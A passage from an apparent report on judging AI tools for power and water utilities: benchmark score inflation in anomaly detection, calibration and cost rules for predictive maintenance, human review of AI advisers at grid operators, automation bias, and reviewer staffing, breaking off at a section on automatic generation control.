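The low scores may exaggerate how hard the attacks are to detect. The chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness) signals that Neji and colleagues attacked were random noise around a constant level, so a detector couldn't compare one signal with another as it could in a real network. The dataset can't test contamination detection either, because every sample that received a quality rating was rated "Very Good". It is useful for showing how much a careless test can inflate a score.

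### The dispute over SWaT scores

Many published detectors rely on one test bed, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down working treatment plant that produces about five gallons a minute. The most widely used recording, from 2015, covers seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. Researchers count between 35 and 41 attacks, depending on how they group them.

In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), Koistinen and colleagues tested detectors on 41 attacks. One attack lasted ten hours and accounts for more than 40% of all attack readings, so a detector that caught only this attack and raised no false alarms would have an F1 score of at least 0.57. An autoencoder scored 0.72 but caught only 5 attacks. The researchers' own model scored 0.77 and caught 15. An older method caught 33 but also flagged 86% of normal readings.

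Point adjustment inflates scores further. Under this rule, if a detector flags any reading during an attack, the scorer counts every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose a detector flags 0.17% of readings at random. A ten-hour attack contains 3,600 readings at ten-second intervals, so the detector will almost certainly flag at least one and receive credit for all 3,600. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that a random detector flagging this share of readings scored 0.96 on WADI, a related water distribution test bed.

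Kim and colleagues argued in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) that point adjustment can make random anomaly scores look state of the art. Sarfraz and colleagues later found the same on SWaT, where random guessing scored 0.963 with point adjustment, higher than any of the seven published methods they tested. Without the adjustment, guessing scored 0.218, roughly what a detector would get by flagging every reading.

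Point adjustment does have a practical rationale. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that plant staff care whether the software detected an event and care little how many readings crossed the threshold. Scoring every reading separately also has faults. Sørbø and Ruocco, in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), point out that it gives long events more weight than short ones, and *RoCA* (2025) calls it too harsh when detectors flag only part of an anomaly.

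Defenders of point adjustment are right that events matter more than individual readings. But the method still weights each detected attack by its length, so one lucky flag during a long attack can outweigh hundreds of false alarms. Counting detected events and false alarm events separately would meet the plant's needs without this distortion.

Newer scores help, though researchers can still misuse them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several on other datasets by scoring random detectors. A single random attempt rarely did well on any of them. But when Lyu kept the best of three attempts, one popular score rated random guessing nearly as highly as the best real detector on a quarter of the series. Scores based on precision and recall mostly remained reliable, even after 41 attempts. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs a vendor made before choosing the one it advertises.

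The results also raise doubts about complicated models. Sarfraz and colleagues found that PCA scored 0.833 on SWaT without point adjustment, against 0.810 for the best published deep learning model they tested. They also trained simple linear copies of two published deep models, and the copies scored almost the same on SWaT. Following common practice, they picked each threshold using the test data, so these scores are better than a plant could expect in live use. They call SWaT flawed and want researchers to stop using it, but their evidence is mainly a personal communication and an earlier paper. Researchers were still using SWaT in 2026.

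### Before an alarm may trigger an action

A detector should first run in shadow mode at the site where it will work. Its record should list the real events it caught and missed, its false alarms, and how long each detection took. Staff should also run a range check, a physical check or principal component analysis on the same data. If the simple method does as well, it is the better choice, because engineers can work out why it raised an alarm.

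The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the action. At 1.7% precision there are 58 false alarms for every real one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if catching a fault saves more than 58 times the cost of a needless action. Sending a technician to look at a transformer might meet that condition, but cutting power to a neighbourhood probably wouldn't. The ten-reading rule reduces the number to about 1.6 false alarms for every real one, which could justify starting a standby pump.

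Anomalies are rare, so there are few cases to test a detector on. One that has caught nine out of ten faults could have a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Operators can add cases by replaying old faults and staging safe ones, such as opening a hydrant to imitate a leak. False actions, where the AI responds to a fault that isn't there, are a little easier to assess. If they occur at random, three years without one, or one year without one at three similar sites, is enough to show with 95% confidence that a site will average fewer than one a year.

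The detector also needs to distinguish a failed sensor from a real fault in the process. If a level sensor fails and reads zero, an automatic response could start the pumps and overflow a full tank. Requiring a second, independent measurement, such as flow or pressure, to agree guards against this and removes many other false alarms. Detection, including any wait for repeated readings, has to fit within the time available for the response.

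A successful trial applies only to the plant as it was at the time. After someone replaces a sensor, adds a large customer or reroutes a main, the alarm should go back to advisory mode until staff have checked the threshold against new data from normal operation.

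## Judging AI that predicts equipment failure

An anomaly detector can detect that a transformer is running unusually hot today. Predictive maintenance software estimates how likely the transformer is to fail within a set period, such as a year, or how long it will keep working (its remaining useful life). An operator can weigh that estimate against the price of a repair.

An estimate of remaining life is harder to produce than an alarm, because the software has to learn from failures as well as from normal operation. In *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020), Miller and Dubrawski reviewed the research and found that teams with enough failure records usually predict remaining life directly, while others mainly use anomaly detection. Either kind of tool has to do better than the operator's current policy, which is usually to repair equipment after it breaks or service it on a fixed schedule.

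### How the software makes a prediction

PG&E's *Distribution Event Probability Models Version 4 (DEPM v4) Documentation* (2024) describes a machine learning model that estimates which overhead transformers will fail during a wildfire season. Its most influential inputs include peak load, age and temperature. PG&E trained it on 5,895 failures and tested it on 1,945 others.

Much of the work went into the labels, the records of what failed and why. PG&E's staff combined outage logs, ignition records, inspections and emergency repair notices. They searched repair notes for keywords because the cause in the outage log might date from the first technician's visit. They also used yearly snapshots of the equipment database to link each failure to the unit that failed, even if a crew had since removed it. Still, many of the fuses that failed did not appear on the company's map until the year of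 their failure, so a model could mistake a new map entry for a sign of danger even though the fuse itself was not new.

Engineers can also predict failures from the physics of the equipment. *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025) forecasts the load on each transformer, calculates how hot it will get and how fast the heat will age it, and converts that ageing into a failure probability using statistics from real transformers. This method relies less on a utility's own failure records, but the paper's results come from simulation.

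A prediction of remaining life is of little use without its spread. Suppose two transformers each have five years left on average. If the first fails at random, at a constant rate, it has an 18% chance of failing in the next year. If the second wears out predictably, give or take a year, its chance is about 0.003%.

### Why failures are missing from the data

Most machines in a maintenance database haven't failed yet. Suppose a utility installed 100 pumps ten years ago, and ten have failed, after six years on average. Averaging only those ten gives an average life of six years, which the other 90 pumps have already outlasted. Counting those 90 as if they failed today gives 9.6 years, which is also too low. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns against both shortcuts. Survival analysis, the standard remedy, counts each working pump as lasting more than ten years.

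The method can't make up for having very few failures. *Cycling into the workshop* (2024), a study of Barcelona's shared bicycles, found the largest errors for chains, which had fewer records than other parts and a much higher share of records with no failure.

Good maintenance removes still more failures from the data. PG&E's model for capacitor banks, which help hold voltage steady on long lines, scored 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Staff suspect yearly inspections are the reason, since crews may already be fixing the faults that give some warning. A shortage of training data alone is unlikely to explain the low score, because the capacitor model had 215 failures to learn from, while the model for voltage regulators had 154 and scored 0.62.

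Past maintenance can also distort a model's predictions. If crews service the hottest transformers every spring, those transformers rarely fail, and a model trained on their records may treat heat as harmless. If an operator then stopped servicing them, they would soon fail more often. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) tries to avoid this by estimating how often the same machine would fail under different amounts of maintenance. This requires records of what crews did, and it works poorly if they serviced every hot transformer, because there are no unserviced ones to compare.

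PG&E made a simpler correction for safety settings that prevent fires by cutting power sooner, because these settings also cause extra outages. In its worked example, the settings are active on 15% of days and raise outages by 10% on those days, which adds 1.5% overall. PG&E therefore divides ten recorded outages by 1.015, which gives about 9.85.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that a catastrophic failure can destroy the machine's data along with the machine, which is another reason the worst failures may be missing from the records.

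### When a repair is worth its cost

The basic rule is to intervene when:

failure probability × failure cost > cost of planned work

If a transformer has a 5% chance of a failure that would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000, which justifies an $80,000 repair. The repair breaks even at a 4% chance of failure ($80,000 / $2 million). Software that raised an alarm only when failure was more likely than not would ignore this transformer. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) therefore searched for the alarm threshold with the lowest total cost. It assumed that a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the break-even probability near 2%.

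The rule assumes that the work prevents the failure. If the repair succeeds only seven times in ten, it avoids an expected loss of $70,000 and isn't worth $80,000. Replacing equipment early also wastes some of its useful life, and *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) includes a penalty for this. If the old transformer still had $30,000 of use left in it, the total cost of replacing it would be $110,000, and waiting would be better.

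A crew that waits will usually do the work later. Suppose the 5% chance of failure covers the next year, with the risk spread evenly, and the line is due for a routine outage in three months. The chance of failure before then is about 1.25%, which gives an expected loss of $25,000. If doing the work during the routine outage saves more than that, the crew should wait.

The cost of a failure also depends on the rest of the system. If a pump has a working standby, its failure might cost $15,000, so a $6,000 overhaul is worthwhile only above a 40% chance of failure. Without the standby, the failure might cost $150,000, which lowers the threshold to 4%. The operator has to work out these costs, even if a vendor supplies the probability of failure.

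### When the probability is wrong

A model is well calibrated if about 5% of the machines to which it gives a 5% chance actually fail. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that cost rules like the one above give the best decisions on average when the probabilities are calibrated. Without that, the rule can recommend the wrong choice:

| Model's estimate | True chance | Decision from the estimate | True expected loss | Better decision |
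|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | Repair for $80,000 | $40,000 | Wait |
| 3% | 6% | Wait | $120,000 | Repair for $80,000 |

The score that developers most often publish, AUC (area under the curve), doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. PG&E's transformer model has an AUC of 0.77, which means it ranks a transformer that failed above one that didn't 77% of the time. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but it would lower a transformer's predicted chance of failure from 5% to 2.5% and cancel the repair.

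Rebalancing training data to make up for scarce failures is a common cause of bad calibration. If 1% of machines fail, developers may change the mix so that half the examples are failures. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model gives a machine with a true 1% risk a score of about 50%.

Staff can check calibration by counting how many machines failed among those given roughly the same probability of failure. Among 1,000 transformers rated at 5%, they should see about 50 failures, give or take 14. Twenty would be clear evidence that the model's probabilities are too high. A small utility with 40 such transformers would expect two failures, but it would see none about 13% of the time even if the 5% estimate were correct, so it would need to pool its records with other utilities'.

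### Transformers

PG&E's 0.77 is a respectable result on records the model had not seen, up from 0.63 for the previous version. But the records end in 2022, and the test measured how well the model predicted failures, not whether using it prevented any. Averaged across the possible thresholds, only about 1.2% of the transformers the model flagged failed that season. The model is good enough for deciding which transformers to inspect first, but its predictions do little to justify replacing every transformer it flags.

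Entergy, a utility serving parts of the southern United States, uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failing. In *We’re taking steps to advance reliability across our region*, Entergy says this prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes in one year. It reports no comparison group. If it counted every replaced transformer as a prevented outage, it assumed that every prediction was right.

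Accounts of what the system does also differ. Stewart and colleagues present it as closed-loop optimisation that reroutes power automatically. Entergy describes planned maintenance with advance notice to customers, which is much closer to advisory mode. Anyone citing the 536 outages as evidence for autonomous grid control should first check which account is correct.

A utility could get better evidence by choosing flagged transformers whose failure would do little harm, replacing a random half and monitoring the rest. It could also open the units it removes to see whether they were failing.

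### Water pumps and pipes

The evidence for water equipment is harder to use. Water Online's *How AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance Is Reducing Downtime In Water Treatment Plants*, a trade article from August 2026, says utilities can now identify potential failures days or weeks ahead, and cites "industry research" for large reductions in downtime. A buyer should ask for the name of a plant, its failure counts before and after the AI was introduced, and any other changes made there.

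A model that predicts failures in buried pipes first has to beat a list of the pipes sorted by age. If it picks much the same pipes as the list, the utility doesn't need to buy it. *Machine Learning Models for Reinforced Concrete Pipes Condition Prediction* (2025), a study of sewers in Wisconsin, notes that earlier research consistently found age to be the most important factor in deterioration. It also notes that the historical data needed to calibrate conventional models is often missing or incomplete.

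### Trucks and warehouse machines

*An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) used recorded data from Scania trucks to predict the failure of an engine part. The chosen model outperformed competing models and identified 51 of the 60 test trucks closest to failure. However, it also put most of the healthy trucks (2,928 of 4,903) in the same category, so only 1.7% of the trucks it placed there belonged in it.

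The contest that supplied the data penalized a model 500 points for calling a truck healthy when it was about to fail, and 10 for the opposite mistake. The model's total penalty was 37,733 points, about 24% less than the 49,671 it would have received for flagging every truck as about to fail. Flagging none would have scored 56,100. One earlier published model scored the same as flagging every truck. If the penalty for needless workshop visits were doubled, this model would do worse than flagging no trucks, unless someone retuned it. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn the policy into a kind of preventive maintenance.

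*AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) includes a field test with only 11 usable service events. Even a model that caught all 11 could have a true detection rate as low as 76%. Some of those services were also scheduled by date or owner preference, so predicting them is different from predicting a breakdown.

*Military Readiness*, a 2022 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Department of Defense had no firm plans to measure the results of predictive maintenance 20 years after telling the military services to begin it.

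Warehouse AI that diagnoses faults is easily mistaken for AI that predicts them. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that Amazon uses in live operations. When a reading on a robotic conveyor crosses a threshold, the agent follows the company's written procedures to find the cause. That may shorten a stoppage, but the agent starts work only after something has gone wrong. Its 94% agreement with experts comes from a separate task, processing inventory tickets, so it isn't evidence about machine failures.

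### A specification for a generator

Guidance from CISA and its partners includes a fictional assessment of AI for an industrial generator, which is a good first draft of a specification. The software has to detect potential failures 30 days in advance, cut downtime by 25% and lower maintenance costs by 15%. False alarms have to be rare, and alerts have to give staff enough context to act. These are targets for an imaginary plant, so a vendor can't cite them as typical results.

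A real contract needs more numbers. If the generators were down for 200 hours last year and cost $400,000 to maintain, the targets are 150 hours and $340,000. The contract should also state what share of failures the software must catch and how many false alarms count as "rare". An alarm ten days before a failure misses the 30-day target, even if the crew acts on it in time. And 30 days' warning is too short if a replacement part takes 12 weeks to arrive.

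The 25% drop in failures is difficult to verify. If failures occur at random, a plant needs roughly 110 of them before installation, and an equally long period afterwards, to distinguish a 25% drop from chance. A site with two generators will never have that many failures. It can pool results with similar sites, or examine the parts it removes, which also helps address the risk of premature replacement that the guidance names. The cost target needs watching as well, because a plant can cut maintenance spending by 15% by doing less maintenance, and the resulting failures may not occur for years.

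### Review by a person, and automatic shutdown

With 30 days' warning, a person has time to review the prediction and order a test before deciding whether to repair. Suppose 20 transformers each have a 5% chance of a $2 million failure. The rule justifies repairing every one, which would cost $1.6 million and prevent one failure on average. If a $2,000 test could pick out the one that is failing, the utility would spend $40,000 on tests and $80,000 on a single repair. If the test missed one failing transformer in ten but raised no false alarms, the expected cost would be about $312,000, still far less than repairing all 20.

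If the software disconnects the transformer itself, it is a closed-loop controller, and a false alarm costs much more. If the disconnection interrupts customers at a cost of $50,000, for example, the planned work costs $130,000 in total, and a 5% risk of failure no longer justifies it. The cost also changes from hour to hour, since losing the transformer matters more when a neighbouring one is already out for repair.

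A heatwave may also push the predicted failure risk of dozens of transformers over the threshold on the same afternoon, when customers need them most. Disconnecting the first few would shift their load to the others and raise the predicted risk there too. Software that scores each transformer separately would not detect this, but a person looking at the whole network probably would.

Operators seldom have a good reason to accept that risk, because conventional protection already handles sudden faults and a failure that is weeks away leaves time for a person to decide. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop, and Stewart and colleagues say high-consequence automatic actions may need a fallback and manual control. The software can still open a work order and reserve a crew and a spare part by itself, because a planner can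 cancel those the next morning.

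## Using AI as an adviser while a person decides

Detection and prediction software can show that something is wrong or soon will be. Advisory software also recommends what to do. The newest advisers are AI agents that look up procedures, run grid simulations and write up the results in plain language. A person then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Grid operators like this arrangement because it keeps their staff in charge. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid and that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever".

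Having a person approve the AI's advice protects the grid only if that person notices when the advice is bad, and in several experiments people often didn't. Approval may also require more staff than a control room has.

### Reviewing planned outages in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, has one of the most advanced AI advisers in live use. Owners of power plants and lines send CAISO a request before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. If a request names the wrong line, the next day's studies will include a line that isn't available. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the project, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare checking these requests to airport security, because staff have to verify every entry and a single error can have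 serious consequences.

Open Access Technology International (OATI), a software supplier, built a set of agents called Genie to help the reviewers. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one agent reads the notes attached to forms, using CAISO's own dictionary of operating terms, and flags discrepancies. It might, for example, flag a form that lists a transformer when the notes also mention a line. Another agent searches past outages for similar equipment, locations and procedures to anticipate problems. A third writes a nightly summary for the reviewers.

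*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, OATI executive Khuhro's report on a 2026 industry panel, describes AI advisers now in live use. A workflow agent reviews the day's outages and writes the nightly report. An advisor agent answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations. A recon agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. OATI also lists "autonomous agents", which combine these jobs and start when an event triggers them, but don't approve outages. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority.

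Khuhro reports that more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day, and that reviewing them takes analysts roughly 40 hours, or about 3.4 minutes per request. Genie analyses the 500-plus requests for the next day in under eight minutes, or about one second each.

Genie's eight minutes are only computing time, so they don't replace all 40 hours of work. The reviewers start afterwards, and they would still need almost 12 hours if they spent one minute on each of the 700 requests. If Genie flagged a tenth of the requests and they read only those at the old pace, they would need about four hours. That saves more time, but it relies on Genie to flag nearly every faulty request, and Khuhro doesn't report how many it misses.

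The figures also need a better source. Khuhro attributes the results to CAISO, but OATI sells the product. CAISO's own account dates from the pilot and includes neither the 40 hours nor the eight minutes. Latitude Media found that during the pilot CAISO was still working out how long a review took by hand, so the 40 hours may be a rough estimate. A utility considering a similar tool should ask CAISO for review times from before and after it started using Genie, and for the errors staff found in requests Genie had passed.

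Most of this work deals with grid conditions a day or more ahead, so people have hours to disagree with the software. Good results would not show that an AI adviser helps during an emergency.

### Advisers still in development

NLR, the US national laboratory, is working on AI for grid emergencies. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced eGridGPT, which combines a large language model with a digital twin of the grid. It follows an operator's usual routine of noticing the alarms, recalling a similar case, simulating a response and then issuing instructions. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* lists two uses for it, which are handling 1,000 alarms an hour and automating outage studies, with 1,000 scenarios run in 30 minutes.

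The laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, interprets alarms and shows the operator yes-or-no questions. In Kroposki's example, the questions are whether to restart a data link to substations that have stopped reporting, whether to re-run a power-flow calculation, and whether to change generators' output because frequency is falling. The questions look alike on the screen, but they carry different risks. Re-running a calculation unnecessarily does no harm, so the software could do it automatically and save the operator's attention for the generators, where a wrong "yes" could make the emergency worse. If frequency is falling as fast as in the earlier power plant example, the operator won't have time to answer.

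SEA-IT remains a research tool. In June 2026, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) showed a dashboard running on a local model, since utilities avoid cloud services for this work. The obstacles Choi lists include confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training and extreme events that are missing from the model's training data. Neither Choi nor Kroposki reports results from a live control room.

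A more basic weakness of language models is that they can produce a plausible figure for the load on a line without calculating it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) therefore has its agents call a power-flow solver, a conventional program that calculates voltages and line loads from the physics of the network. Khuhro describes agents that look for overloads, choose a remedy and run the standard calculations again to check it.

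The line in the earlier example can carry 900 MVA for four hours and would be loaded to 940 after a fault. If an agent recommends cutting a nearby plant's output by 60 MW, the solver calculates that each megawatt cut takes half an MVA off the line, so the load would fall only to 910. The agent has to try again, and a cut of 80 MW would bring the load down to 900.

A solver can't correct bad inputs. PNNL warns that language models invent types of data that don't exist and sometimes write queries in the wrong language, and that stale data leads to invalid answers. If the agent loads yesterday's network, the solver will calculate flows for that network instead of the current one.

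The French transmission operator RTE is trying a similar design for planning and operating studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system in which a planning agent breaks a request into steps, an engineer approves the plan, and other agents run the simulations. The engineer checks again before each new round, partly because EU law calls for human oversight. In preliminary tests on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid, an agent completed a study of what happens when one piece of equipment fails. Picault and Goubet haven't yet measured how often it succeeds.

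RTE's agent can export a script that repeats the study without any AI, so a colleague can check the work independently. But the full results are too long for the language model to read at once, so the software first filters out limit violations that it classes as unimportant. If it removes one that matters, neither the agent nor the engineer will see it unless somebody asks for the detailed results.

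Water utilities are a little further behind. *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance*, a supplier's announcement published by Water Online on 1 December 2026, describes agents that will be able to act "under human supervision", with people keeping control of "high-impact decisions". That could mean a person approves every action, or only the important ones. A buyer should ask for a list of every action the agent can take, such as drafting a work order or changing a pump's setpoint, and who has to approve each one.

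### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. A CAISO reviewer could make either mistake. An approval step guards only against wrong advice, because if Genie fails to flag a faulty request, the reviewer has no warning to approve or reject.

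The clearest numbers come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
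|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose a grid adviser makes 200 recommendations and ten are wrong. If operators caught errors at the same rates as these radiologists, the most experienced would let five or six through and the least experienced would let eight through. Both groups would fall far short of the 90% success that Bridges allows for a well-drilled response to an alarm, so an approval step shouldn't get the same credit without its own test.

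Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them much less accurate than they were unaided. An operator who would have noticed a problem without an AI adviser may therefore miss it when the adviser is wrong.

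Other studies found a weaker effect or none, and motivation may be part of the reason. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments, since their notes looked much the same with and without it. But that doesn't show how the doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

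Control-room operators are trained and have a great deal at stake, so they may do better than the radiologists. But they also work under time pressure and see the same software give good advice for months, which is likely to make them less careful. None of these experiments tested grid or water operators, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A utility therefore needs to measure its own operators' error rate rather than rely on one from another profession.

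### Operators who mostly watch

People also get worse at noticing failures when automation seldom fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automatic monitoring system in 30-minute sessions. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with consistently reliable automation detected far fewer of its failures than those with erratic automation. Volunteers detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

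People who rely on an automated adviser are also slower to take over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave volunteers a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of rule-based adviser. When the system failed, volunteers who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions stayed more aware of the situation.

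A small delay can make a workable plan fail. The plan for the draining water tank allowed the operator ten minutes to work out that a pump had failed, and it had seven minutes to spare. If an operator who has grown used to an adviser needs 20 minutes when it is down, the plan fails. Some timed drills should therefore be run with the adviser switched off.

Language models may keep people from noticing that they are losing skills. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. A New York audit of utilities' AI use also warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

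### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the AI advisers in a control room produce 200 recommendations an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes 400 minutes of work every hour, so the control room needs seven people who do nothing else. If phone calls and breaks leave each person 45 minutes an hour for checking, it needs nine.

| Reviewers | Checked per hour at two minutes each | Added to the backlog each hour | Time for each if they check all 200 |
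|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 200 | 0 | 2 min 6 s |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 1 min 30 s |
| 3 | 90 | 110 | 54 s |
| 1 | 30 | 170 | 18 s |

If five reviewers each take two minutes per recommendation, 200 recommendations will be waiting after four hours, and a new one will wait 80 minutes for review. The grid will have changed by then, so advice about a line that may stay overloaded for only 15 minutes will be useless.

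If three reviewers try to keep up instead, they have 54 seconds for each. Hurrying makes them rely more on the software they are supposed to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical professionals assessed tissue samples with AI advice, found that time pressure moved their judgements closer to the AI's.

Managers may also let the software go ahead when nobody has objected in time. PJM investigated this kind of automatic approval for its dispatch in 2020. This clears the backlog, but it puts the software in closed-loop control whenever the staff are busy. If managers intend that, the software needs the limits and testing of a closed-loop controller. Otherwise, unreviewed recommendations should expire, and the fallback should handle the problem.

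Average workload understates the staff needed, because alarms and recommendations arrive together in storms. A control room that averages 200 recommendations an hour might get 600 in its worst hour, which would take 20 people to review. Few utilities could keep that many reviewers on shift, so they have to reduce the number of recommendations that need a full check.

### Making the review count

Ranking recommendations by risk saves the most work. Suppose 20 of the 200 could interrupt service to customers or would be hard to reverse. Spending five minutes on each of these takes 100 minutes. Checking a random tenth of the other 180, at two minutes each, takes another 36, so three people can do all the checking with time to spare.

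However, 162 recommendations now take effect without anyone's approval, so a person is at best on the loop, monitoring them and able to step in. These recommendations should be limited to actions the utility would let software take by itself, such as running another simulation or drafting a work order. The ranking should also use fixed criteria, such as the number of customers affected, rather than the AI's own confidence, because a model that misreads a situation may also misjudge how risky its advice is.

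Random checks measure the adviser's quality but don't stop a particular mistake. If 5% of the low-risk recommendations are wrong, an hour's sample of 18 has about a 40% chance of containing no errors. The 144 checked over an eight-hour shift will almost certainly contain some. By the end of the shift, staff would learn that the adviser was unreliable, but most of the bad recommendations would already have gone through.

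For the high-risk recommendations, it matters which evidence the screen shows. Explanations don't reliably help, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they can increase trust in a wrong answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An operator can quickly check a line's calculated load before and after the proposed action, the age of the data, and the relevant passage of a procedure. A fluent paragraph about why the action is sensible is much harder to check.

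Asking operators to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying aircraft, participants gave their own answer, saw a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Deciding first gives up much of the time the adviser was meant to save, because operators have to do the analysis themselves. It makes sense for the 20 risky recommendations when there are minutes to spare, but not for all 200.

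Staff also need practice without the adviser. CAISO could give its analysts a random batch of outage requests each week with Genie's flags removed. This would maintain their skill at finding errors, and comparing their results with Genie's would show what each had missed. Experience seems to protect people from automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, more training cut the odds of this bias by about 90%, but the sample is too small for that figure to be reliable. Experienced staff may also ignore good advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

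The most direct test of an approval step is to plant wrong recommendations in a training simulator and count how many the operators reject. If they catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The test should also include correct recommendations, since an operator who rejects everything would catch every error but make the adviser useless. It should run at the pace of a bad storm, when operators have less time for each decision.

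In live operation, the same comparison requires a record of what the AI read, what it recommended and what the person then did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert as saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. After an outage, such a utility couldn't tell whether its operator had approved bad advice or overruled good advice, so it should improve its record-keeping before it installs the adviser.

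## Letting AI balance load on the grid

A learned controller for the grid has to do better than the automatic controls that already act without human approval. Several learned controllers have done well in simulation, and most are fast enough. On real grids, though, almost everything that acts by itself is still conventional automation.

### Five layers of balancing

When a large power plant trips, the inertia of the remaining generators is the first thing to make up for the lost power. Inertia is a property of the machines, so it involves no decision that AI could take over.

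Governors and batteries respond next, adding power in proportion to the frequency error. RTE (2025), which runs France's transmission grid, calls this the primary reserve and expects it within 30 seconds. This reserve stops the fall but doesn't bring the frequency back to normal. Automatic generation control (AGC) does that over the next few minutes, and the five-minute dispatch then looks for the cheapest way to replace the lost plant.

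Network switching, the fifth layer, changes where power flows. Replacement power comes from different places and may overload lines that were fine before. Suppose two 100 MW plants feed a substation with two outgoing lines, and the lines' electrical properties send 130 MW down one and 70 MW down the other. If the first line has a limit of 120 MW, the operator could pay a plant to produce less, or split the substation so that each plant feeds its own line and each line carries 100 MW. Splitting the substation costs almost nothing, but each plant then depends on a single line.

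RTE spent about €150 million in 2024 paying plants to change their output, and it estimates that the yearly cost could reach €500 million by 2035. Better switching would therefore be worth a lot.

### The error that AGC corrects

Each grid operator in North America balances its own area and trades power with its neighbours. AGC should correct the area's own shortfall without interfering when a neighbour has one. It uses a single number, the area control error. Without a small correction for faulty metering, the formula is:

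area control error = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10 × bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The bias is how much the area's power balance normally changes when the frequency moves by 0.1 Hz. It is negative because output rises when frequency falls. Multiplying it by 10 gives the change per hertz.

Suppose an area should be exporting 500 MW but exports 480. Its bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, and the frequency is 0.02 Hz low:

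(480 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = −20 − 20 = −40 MW

Generation has to rise by 40 MW. Half of that restores the promised export, and the other half is the area's share of the effort to raise the frequency.

If the area were exporting 520 MW at the same low frequency, the error would be 20 − 20 = 0. The extra 20 MW is the help its governors should be providing to a neighbour that is short of power. A controller that responded only to exports would cut generation by 20 MW and undo that help.

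Conventional AGC uses a fixed formula to turn the error into new targets. The formula typically combines the present error with its running total, and sometimes with its rate of change. Engineers tune it for typical conditions, so it may respond too slowly or too strongly when wind and solar supply much of the power. A learned controller might adapt better.

### A learned controller for generation

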